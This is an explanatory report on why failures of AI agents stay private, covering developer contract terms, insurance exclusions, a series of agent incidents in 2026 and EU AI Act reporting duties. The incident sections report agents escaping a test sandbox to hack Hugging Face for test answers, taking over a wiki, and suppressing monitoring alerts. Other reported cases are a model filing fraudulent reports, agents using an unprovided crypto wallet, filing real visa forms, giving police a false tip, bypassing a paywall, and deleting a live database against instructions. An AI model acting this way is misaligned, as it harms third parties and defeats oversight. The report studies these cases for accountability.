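In the dental example, the company has a contract with the coding agent's vendor, and the vendor has one with the model developer. The developers' standard terms show what a vendor can pass on. The table compares the services agreement OpenAI published for business customers in May 2025 with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* as of November 2026. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* records a later version of OpenAI's agreement, dated 1 January 2026, with the same limit on damages. Large customers may negotiate different terms.

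| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Effect on disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other party's confidential information | The recipient may not give it to outsiders | The same | Forbids it without permission |
| Public statements about the relationship | Each party needs the other's written permission | No such rule for customers | OpenAI's clause forbids or delays it |
| Security problems | The customer must report unauthorised access | The customer must report a compromised account or malicious attack | Requires a private notice |
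| Lawsuits that the other party has agreed to cover | The party seeking cover must give prompt notice | The same | Requires a private notice |
| Disclosure that the law requires | Allowed, after reasonable efforts to notify the other party | Allowed, with prompt notice and help in narrowing it | Permits it but may delay it |

The security clauses do not require the vendor to tell the developer that an authorised agent deleted a customer's database, or the developer to warn the vendor that the same model has deleted databases elsewhere. Both developers have separate terms for personal data, but an agent can fail without a personal data breach.

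The confidentiality clauses restrict explanations most. Suppose the vendor asks the developer why the model confused the two databases, and the developer replies with a technical analysis marked confidential. The vendor may share the analysis with its own staff and certain others working for it, but neither developer's list of permitted recipients includes customers. The vendor can tell the dental company what it found in its own logs, but it needs permission to pass on the developer's explanation.

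Both contracts also limit what the developer can disclose, because they treat a customer's prompts and the outputs it receives as the customer's confidential information. This protects the clinics' patients, among others, but a developer that noticed the same failure at six customers generally could not publish the sessions without their permission, even to warn everyone else.

OpenAI's clause on public statements could affect a company that wants to disclose an AI failure publicly. A post saying that the company uses an OpenAI model, and that the model deleted its data, is arguably a statement about the relationship. Anthropic (2024) had a similar rule for customers who used its models through Google's cloud, and neither side could publicly discuss the customer's use without permission. Anthropic's current commercial terms have no such rule, so these restrictions are avoidable.

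Neither developer's main contract includes a non-disparagement clause (a promise not to criticise the other party) or a general ban on publishing test results. However, OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* limits what customers can publish about their audits and inspections by making the results OpenAI's confidential information. Both main contracts also prohibit reverse engineering, which might deter a customer from probing a model to find out why it failed.

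### Who pays for the failure

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's costs if an outsider sues them. Both developers indemnify their customers against intellectual property claims, but neither main contract covers a clinic's claim over deleted bookings. OpenAI's agreement requires the customer to indemnify OpenAI against claims related to applications the customer has built. A vendor that sells a coding agent built on an OpenAI model could therefore have to pay OpenAI's legal costs as well as its own.

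OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users of its agentic features responsible for the agent's actions and for setting appropriate limits on it. If the dental company used such a feature and admitted that it had given the agent an administrator's account, it would be admitting to a choice that the terms made its responsibility.

Both developers also cap most damages at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A customer that paid $24,000 in that period and lost $2 million could usually recover no more than $24,000, and the contracts exclude many indirect losses. With so little to recover, the customer has less reason to send the developer a detailed complaint. OpenAI's cap does not apply to gross negligence, which gives the company a reason not to document serious flaws internally, because a report showing that it knew of a flaw and ignored it could help a customer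 recover more than the cap.

OpenAI's agreement excludes claims for lost profits and other indirect losses, except when a party breaches confidentiality. A customer that published OpenAI's confidential explanation of a failure could therefore be liable for indirect losses, which it usually could not claim from OpenAI for the failure itself. The same overall cap on damages would apply to both claims.

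Disputes under both contracts go to arbitration after an informal period of 45 days for Anthropic and 60 for OpenAI, and arbitration normally produces no public record of the evidence. The indemnity terms also favour settlements without admissions. Anthropic's terms let the indemnified party reasonably reject a settlement that requires it to admit wrongdoing, and OpenAI's require that party's consent to any settlement that admits liability. Settling parties can also add confidentiality or non-disparagement terms, so the dispute most likely to establish who caused a failure may end without any public explanation.

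### What legal duties leave uncovered

Both contracts allow disclosures that the law requires, but their confidentiality clauses can still slow mandatory reporting. The vendor must notify the developer before sending a regulator the developer's technical analysis. Under Anthropic's terms, it must also cooperate fully with efforts to prevent or narrow the disclosure. A firm facing a short deadline might find it easier to leave the analysis out of its first report.

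The exception also applies only "to the extent" that the law requires disclosure. If the vendor reports a failure as a precaution, unsure whether it meets the reporting threshold, it may breach the contract if no duty existed. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to interpret the threshold narrowly and to send only what the form requires. A regulator could reduce this problem by formally requesting the information, if the law lets it compel an answer.

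The exception does not apply to voluntary reports, such as an account of a near miss that no law covers, a warning to other firms, a submission to a public database, or an explanation to the clinics that goes beyond any required notice. The dental company can still describe its own mistakes, and it owns its prompts and the agent's outputs. But a public account that leaves out the suppliers' explanations may show only that an agent deleted a database, which will not help another company much. A firm that wants to publish more should negotiate for that right before signing, because the supplier has little reason to agree after a failure.

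### How insurance affects reporting

Insurance policies can require disclosure, but only to the insurer. Schwarcz and colleagues explain that standard US general liability policies require a firm to notify its insurer of any accident that may lead to a claim. If the dental company's policy had a similar condition, it would probably have to report the deletion, but not a near miss. The notice could later embarrass the company by showing that it expected claims while perhaps telling clinics about "a technical fault".

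Insurance policies can also discourage apologies. US general liability policies commonly make a firm bear the cost of any payment it makes or obligation it takes on without the insurer's consent. Some policies elsewhere forbid admissions of liability. The company could still tell clinics that an agent deleted their bookings on Friday evening and that the company restored them on Saturday. If it added that it had been careless and would pay for every missed appointment, it might put its cover at risk. A manager who doesn't know what the policy allows may prefer to say nothing until the insurer replies.

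Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, drafted three:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (a category that includes defamation) arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
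- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products and completed work.

The definition, reproduced in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, applies to systems that learn from data and can create content or responses, including code. A coding agent built on a language model would almost certainly meet this definition.

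General liability policies often do not cover lost data anyway, so the dental company would look first to its cyber policy or its errors and omissions policy, which covers professional mistakes. The law firm Fenwick notes that such policies could cover AI failures without mentioning AI, but insurers are now spelling out what they cover and, more often, exclude. In 2025, the insurer Berkley introduced a much broader exclusion for errors and omissions, directors' and officers', and fiduciary policies. According to Insurance Journal, it extends to any use or development of AI and to the policyholder's own AI procedures.

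These exclusions give a firm a new reason to be vague about the cause. A policy that would cover an engineer's deletion of a database may not cover an agent's. If the policy would otherwise cover $1.5 million of the $2 million that disclosure costs the dental company, an AI exclusion would raise the company's own share from $500,000 to $2 million once it named the agent as the cause. Lying to the insurer would be fraud, but where engineers and agents share an account, the company may be unable to tell who issued the command, and the exclusion gives it less reason to find out.

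It is not yet clear how many policies contain these exclusions. In July 2026, Joe Lam of Verisk, the parent company of the Insurance Services Office, did not know how many insurers were adopting the standard exclusions. McMullin expected insurers to adopt them quickly but thought some might instead cover AI risks for a higher premium, partly because businesses now use AI so widely that a policy excluding it would be hard to sell.

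Insurers' experience with cyberattacks suggests that they may struggle to get detailed reports of agent failures, even though those that cover such failures will need to know how often they happen and what they cost. Schwarcz and colleagues found that insurers almost never received written findings from cyberattack investigators, even when they were paying for the investigation. Lawyers usually answered insurers' factual questions by phone. One broker described lawyers who presented slides but would not let insurers keep copies or photograph them.

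Insurers mostly accepted this because they also paid for any lawsuits and did not want to weaken the policyholder's defence. Some feared that demanding more would drive customers away, and others did not know how to use the reports. After heavy ransomware losses in 2020, one underwriter lacked real data and rebuilt the company's pricing model from their own understanding.

There were some signs of change. One foreign insurer refused to pay until it saw the investigators' report, and another had drafted a policy requiring customers to hand over all such reports. An insurer covering AI agents could go further and require customers to keep session logs and write up every serious failure. For now, insurers probably discourage more reports than they prompt, and those that exclude AI altogether have little reason to collect data about it. Even if insurers start to demand more reports, they would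 receive them in confidence and have a commercial reason not to share what they learned with competitors.

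## How recent agent failures became public, and what followed

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of agents that had broken into or misused other organisations' computer systems. Readers can use the accounts to compare when an agent acted, when the firm running it noticed, and when the affected organisation and the public each found out.

### The Hugging Face breach

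On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Staff had detected the intrusion earlier that week. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had found no tampering with its public models and had told law enforcement, but it was still checking whether the breach affected customers' data. It did not know whose model the agent system used.

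A victim has less to lose from an announcement like this than the firm whose agent did the damage. Hugging Face could blame an intruder, and had a practical reason to speak quickly because users needed to replace their access tokens. Safety filters on commercial AI models blocked analysis of the attack records because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so staff ran an open-weight model on the company's own machines. They worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. A smaller victim without these unusual resources might have had much less to publish.

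The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing the hacking abilities of several models with some safeguards switched off. The test environment was supposed to have no internet access, but the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. Hugging Face later dated the hacking to 9–13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts the number of agents at about 700, citing the state's complaint, and reports that they accessed five customer datasets.

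In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says that a security alert on 19 July led it to the agents' activity, that it connected this activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and that it announced its involvement the next day. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison presents a more detailed timeline, compiled from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. According to Willison, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the newly announced attack had affected OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realised that it was itself the attacker.

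OpenAI (2026) said in its 21 July announcement that its own security team had discovered the activity, while California's lawyers say OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face. Willison's timeline helps reconcile these accounts. It suggests that OpenAI's staff found the intrusion into their own systems but needed Hugging Face to tell them where else the agents had been. If Hugging Face had not noticed the breach, OpenAI might have taken much longer to connect it to the activity its staff had found.

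By 20 July Hugging Face knew who was responsible, so OpenAI had almost no chance of keeping its role secret. Its prompt announcement a day later is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do if nobody else knew.

### What OpenAI published, and what others published first

OpenAI called its announcement preliminary. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that US state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the breach at all, and they credit it with volunteering a summary. They also list what the summary left unanswered, including:

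- how difficult the test environment was to escape, and what instructions and incentives the agents had;
- how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and stop it;
- whether earlier incidents should have warned the company;
- when OpenAI would restart testing, and with what new safeguards.

Journalists and other AI companies asked similar questions. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged questions on 23 July about the breach, and that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date. Hugging Face published a 23-page account later that month, and Fortune noted that OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post at the same time. One disclosed that the agents had also entered four accounts on four other services during the breach, and a few more during other tests.

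OpenAI's full report came out on 26 August, together with an independent one by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. OpenAI's report answered many of the open questions, sometimes to the company's disadvantage, and lawyers often advise firms not to write this kind of account. An internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

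OpenAI also described its losses from the breach. The company had locked away the model mainly responsible, paused some training, moved staff to security work and kept its largest planned training run of one type on hold. It gave no dollar figure but referred to "significant cost and delays" to its research. Most of these losses came from fixing the problem, and a firm that fixed it in secret would have suffered them too, so they should not count towards L, the loss from disclosure.

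What OpenAI now calls the "wiki incident" is a better test of its willingness to disclose, because there was no large company to notice the damage and complain. The public learned of it on 4 September, when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German software developers' site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers had reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

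Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had considered the episode similar to examples of misbehaviour it had already shared. OpenAI added that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting behaviour that does not look like a traditional security incident. The explanation has some merit, since a company that has published one example of a problem may sincerely see little value in publishing the next. But the owner of the tenth website that an agent misuses still needs to know about the misuse, even if researchers would learn nothing new from the case.

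On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which set out a voluntary process for disclosing such behaviour. It also released six reports covering the previous six months. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, had already told Fortune that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that lawmakers should extend the existing rules.

A week after the framework appeared, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI's agents had broken into a Medicare data portal in June. They had not accessed individuals' medical records. Albanese said officials had learned of the breach almost three months after it happened, Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and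 accepted that it should have handled its response better. On 2 October, OpenAI itself announced an intrusion into another Australian agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents. Most had happened in May or June, and *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one incident on 26 June, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet the testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered this in September and disclosed it in October. In another, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. OpenAI did not name the website, so readers could not ask the agency whether or when it had been told.

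### What the lawsuits are about

The first legal response came within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, when fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told the company to preserve all its material on the breach (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Such a letter matters when firms routinely delete logs, because destroying evidence after receiving one is legally dangerous. Pennsylvania's attorney general said in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that the states were also seeking transparency and accountability.

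California went further. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. In its press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta's office accused the company of having "misled and endangered the public".

The suit therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's conduct, but also on its statements. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the breach was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It calls the resulting danger to other people's computer systems a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares.

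The claim about misleading statements mainly concerns what OpenAI said before the breach. The state alleges that the company misled the public by saying it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits fraudulent business practices as well as unlawful and unfair ones. A firm that had promised less about safety might have been less exposed to this claim, which gives firms an unfortunate incentive to promise less.

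The state also objects to how little OpenAI disclosed afterwards. Its lawyers say the company admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The lawyers accuse OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about and of answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. But the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law are not incident reporting laws, so the state could have brought most of the same case even if OpenAI had disclosed every incident on the day it happened.

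No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the state was singling out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published.

Some of those publications are now being used against OpenAI. Boone reports that Bonta cited the company's disclosure that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer advising another developer could reasonably cite this as a reason to publish less.

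The suit's potential cost is hard to estimate. The state wants each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, to pay $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted each misled customer as a violation, the total could be vastly larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and is seeking court orders to change how the company works. Those orders could cost OpenAI more than the penalties.

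Four advocacy groups had filed a private lawsuit four days earlier against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face breach and four other examples, all of which involve OpenAI or Anthropic, the companies that had disclosed the most. Google, Meta and SpaceX were sued despite their silence, though it may have left the plaintiffs with less to say about them.

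### Anthropic's disclosures and a British test

Anthropic's disclosures came in October 2026. In one case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. Hoefer reports that it filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

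The other case was the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs in the private lawsuit cite news coverage saying that it concerned an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police about the July tip in early October, within a couple of weeks of detecting it. The police criticised the delay, which they put at roughly two months. Anthropic did not yet know about the tip in August, but that would have made no difference to a detective who was following the false lead then.

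Neither the State Department nor the police appears to have spoken publicly before Anthropic did, so Anthropic's disclosures are stronger examples of voluntary disclosure than OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. But they came after the Hugging Face breach, California's investigation and weeks of press coverage of OpenAI's agents. A government agency also held the visa applications and might eventually have traced them. Anthropic's decision shows that a firm can disclose before its victims do, but it is unclear whether Anthropic would have done so a year earlier.

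The White House soon said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. The other consequences for Anthropic so far have been criticism and the private lawsuit. The plaintiffs cite the police tip and a separate episode in which the company's Claude model got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data.

A third incident involving an Anthropic model happened outside the company. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was running Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute published its findings in October and said no harm had resulted.

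In this case, the organisation running the agent was a public body whose job is to find and explain dangerous behaviour, and it had no product to protect. About three months still passed between the test and the published investigation. Some delay can reflect the time it takes to work out what an agent did, so a late report does not necessarily mean the organisation was reluctant to disclose.

### Failures at ordinary companies

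Few companies that only use agents or sell products built on them have a disclosure page or let outside researchers examine their tests. Their failures tend to become public when someone outside the company complains.

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent made by the software company Replit when the agent deleted a live database, despite instructions not to make changes. Lemkin noticed almost immediately and soon described the deletion on X. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called it unacceptable, offered a refund and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. The known direct consequences for Replit were a refund, some engineering work and several days of bad publicity.

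The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 became public in much the same way, when the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, posted about it. Both Lemkin and Crane had reason to blame a supplier and attracted a large audience, whereas a dental receptionist who found an empty calendar would have neither.

Failures also become public through leaks. In February 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro had been involved in a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon cloud service in December 2025. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, rather than AI. Both descriptions could be accurate, because an agent can only take actions that its permissions allow. But a company that classifies such an event as user error is unlikely to announce it as an AI failure, and without the leak the public would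 probably not have known that an agent was involved.

### How long each failure stayed private

The table compares the cases for which most dates are known. "Firm" means the company that ran the agent in its own tests or, in the Replit case, the company that sold the agent.

| Failure | When it happened | When the firm knew | When the victim knew | When and how the public knew | Known consequences for the firm |
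|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 9–13 July 2026 | 19–20 July | Week of 13 July, through its own detection | 16 July from the victim; OpenAI's role on 21 July from OpenAI | Delayed research, state and private lawsuits |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 2026 | By September | Almost three months later | 23 September, from the prime minister | Public apology |
| Cryptocurrency payment | 26 June 2026 | September | Unknown | October, from OpenAI | Further bad publicity |
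| Visa applications | May and August 2026 | By October | By October, from Anthropic | October, from Anthropic | Federal attention |
| Philadelphia police tip | July 2026 | Late September | Early October | October, from Anthropic | Police criticism, private lawsuit |
| Replit deletion | July 2025 | Within days | Almost immediately | Within days, from the customer | Refund and product changes |

In several of these cases, most of the delay came before the firm knew about the failure. OpenAI took at least two months to notice the cryptocurrency payment, and Anthropic took about as long to notice the police tip. A rule that requires firms to report within a few days of discovering a failure would have done little to shorten either delay. In the Australian case, however, OpenAI accepted that it should have told the government sooner after discovering the breaches.

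Better monitoring seems to shorten the time between an incident and its disclosure. Forlini reports that an AI model OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports on 6 October, and that the incident was on the company's disclosure page by 16 October. By then, OpenAI had extended its monitoring to all its evaluations and one major type of training. But this is a single case, and the company was under far more pressure in October than in June, so monitoring may not fully explain the faster disclosure.

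How soon a failure becomes public also depends on the victims' ability to detect it. Hugging Face found the intrusion within days with the help of automated detection, and its staff worked around the clock to respond. The Philadelphia police had no obvious way to tell that a tip came from an AI model, and nobody was monitoring DSEwiki. An agent's failure is therefore likely to stay private longest when it affects people with few technical resources, whether or not the firm intends to hide it.

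### How many failures stay hidden

These cases cannot show how common concealment is, because they include only failures that became public. Suppose ten agent failures of a certain kind are publicly known. If half of all such failures become public, about ten more remain unknown to the public. If only one in twenty becomes public, about 190 remain unknown.

Larger collections have the same problem. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond the user's request and also engaged in some deception. METR can only include cases that somebody has documented, and its definition leaves out honest mistakes, such as an agent deleting a live database that it mistakes for a test one. The share of deceptive cases may be high partly because people are more likely to write about an agent that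 lied.

The closest thing to a measurement of how much firms disclose is California's comparison of the incidents OpenAI had published, 27, with those it admitted privately, more than 80. By those counts, OpenAI had published at most about a third. California obtained the larger number only through an investigation, and it is suing OpenAI, so it has an interest in making the gap look large. The two counts may use different definitions, and some of the unpublished incidents may have been minor or still under investigation. Both counts also exclude failures that OpenAI had not detected.

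The figure would not necessarily apply to other firms. By November OpenAI had a public reporting framework and several governments were asking it questions, so it may have been publishing a larger share of its known failures than a company nobody was watching. It was also testing unusually capable models with some safeguards removed, so it may have had far more failures to report. A dental software company might have only one serious agent failure in a year, in which case it would disclose either 0% or 100% of them.

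The cases also don't show whether disclosure benefits a firm. OpenAI disclosed a great deal and was sued, but it had also broken into another company's systems, and the state might have sued over that even if it had disclosed less. A fair comparison would need a similar firm that had successfully hidden a similar failure.

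## Checking whether the EU AI Act requires a report

OpenAI told the European Union's AI regulator about the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, but it did not report its agents' takeover of DSEwiki. Both decisions may have been lawful, because the EU AI Act requires firms to report only certain failures. A firm can check whether it owes a report by answering five questions in order:

1. Did the failure involve a high-risk AI system or a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk?
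2. Is the firm the provider or the deployer?
3. Did one of the harms listed in the Act occur?
4. Did the system or model cause the harm, directly or indirectly?
5. Which deadline applies, and when did it start to run?

The reporting duty for general-purpose models is in force, and since August 2026 the EU has been able to fine firms that ignore it. The duty for high-risk systems has nominally applied since the same month, but it probably won't bind anyone until December 2027.

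### Which systems and models the Act covers

An AI system can be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or running critical infrastructure. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that EU law already requires an outside body to check. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, not on how capable it is or how much damage it does. The dental software company's coding agent would not be high-risk, so nobody would have to file a high-risk report about the deleted bookings, even if they were permanently lost.

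A general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The model inside the coding agent could easily be one of these. If it is, its developer would still have to work through the remaining questions.

It is uncertain whether some systems count as high-risk. In June 2026, the European Commission was still consulting on draft guidelines for classifying them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*.

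### Is the high-risk duty in force?

Article 73 contains the duty to report failures of high-risk systems and was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect. It postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems used for the purposes listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It did not change the date for Article 73, which is in a different chapter. The law firm Steptoe notes that the Omnibus does not change the dates of duties it does not specifically address.

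Article 73 has therefore applied since August, but only to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are among those postponed. Even if a regulator argued that Annex III already shows which systems are high-risk, the provider of a system that fails in December 2026 would probably not have to report the failure. The Omnibus rewrote Article 111(2), which exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules apply, unless their design changes significantly after that date, and any system that fails in December 2026 is already on the market or in service. No court has confirmed this reading, but it is hard to see how a regulator could refute it.

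The exemption could last well beyond 2027. In its explanation of the change, the European Union says that a provider that had one unit of a system on the market in time can keep selling the same type and model under the exemption as long as the design stays the same. A vendor that launched a hiring agent in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without having to report its failures. Vendors update agents often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates count as significant. Replacing the underlying language model seems likely to count, but the Omnibus does not settle this. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

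### Who has to report

The provider has the main duty to report. Under *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), it must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, a national product regulator, in the country where the incident occurred.

The Omnibus sends some of these reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It does so when the same company or group developed both the system and the model it runs on, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. If OpenAI sold a hiring agent built on its own model, it would report failures to the AI Office, but a small vendor that built one on the same model would report to a national authority. Reports on some systems, including those in critical infrastructure and regulated products, still go to national authorities even when one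 company developed both the system and the model.

Separately, under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not respond within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

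Article 26(5) also requires a deployer to stop using a system, and to tell the provider and the authority, if it has reason to think that following the instructions could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, even if no harm has occurred yet. This is the closest the high-risk rules come to requiring reports of near misses. Article 26 is in the postponed part of the Act, so deployers do not have either duty yet.

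Deployers of AI agents also need to check whether they have become providers. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A retailer could do this by telling a general-purpose office agent to reject unsuitable job applicants. The original provider would normally have to help the retailer comply, including by describing the system's known failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. In that case, the retailer could have to report and investigate a failure of a system it knows little about.

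### Which harms count

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

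An agent that breaks into a computer or lies to its user causes a serious incident under this definition only if one of these harms follows. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has broadly criticized the definition's vague or undefined terms, which make it hard to build a reporting process.

The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and accepted comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by early December. The draft is evidence of how the Commission reads the law, but firms cannot rely on it as settled.

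The European Commission's draft treats wrong classifications, large drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour as incidents or malfunctions, but a provider has to report them only if they lead to a listed harm. The draft also explains when each harm is serious enough to require a report.

**Health.** Serious harm includes a life-threatening injury, a stay in hospital, a temporary loss of a bodily function, and a psychological illness that keeps someone from significant daily activities.

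**Critical infrastructure.** A disruption must be reported only if it is both serious and irreversible. One example is the loss of essential records, such as patient data or financial transactions, that nobody can reliably restore. Restoring the records from a backup could therefore remove the duty to report. If the provider does not yet know whether the damage is permanent, it should send an initial report.

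**Property damage** is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The draft adds, a little confusingly, that the cost is not decisive but should exceed 5% of the purchase price. It does not explain how to apply the 5% threshold to a deleted database, which may have no purchase price.

**Fundamental rights.** The Act does not require a breach to be serious, but under the Commission's draft, providers would report only breaches that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, and a credit scoring system that excludes people who live in certain neighbourhoods. The Commission is reasonably concerned that authorities would otherwise receive reports that need no action. However, the draft does not give a number for "large scale", and a court could decide that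 the Act contains no such limit.

Article 73 requires firms that already report incidents under equivalent EU laws, such as those on cybersecurity and financial services, to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The draft applies this limit to critical infrastructure systems listed in Annex III, so reports of a power cut caused by an AI system would usually go to another regulator under another law. Similar limits apply to medical devices. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of Article 73, and the Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law by August 2028.

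### Cause and deadlines

Under the draft, an AI system causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. This applies even if a human decision came between the system's output and the harm. If an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on that reading to choose the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly caused the patient's injury.

The draft excludes harm from users' unexpected errors or unexpected uses of the system, but it includes misuse the provider could reasonably have foreseen. This distinction could be hard to apply to agents, because users give them open-ended instructions and broad permissions. If an agent causes harm after a user gives it an administrator's account, the provider may call granting that access an unexpected error, but a regulator could reply that it was foreseeable because users often do it.

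A provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its AI system and the incident. The table shows the final deadlines, along with those in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for model developers that the Commission published in July 2025.

| Harm | High-risk system, Article 73 | General-purpose model, Code of Practice |
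|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model | Not a listed harm | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if it is a "widespread infringement" | 15 days |

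A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. The draft requires the infringement to be a serious incident as well.

Under Article 73, reporting deadlines run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the serious incident. The mention of the deployer probably refers to cases where the deployer reports because it could not reach the provider. But it could also mean that the provider's deadline starts running when the deployer finds out, so a cautious provider would count from the earlier date. Under the Code of Practice, deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident.

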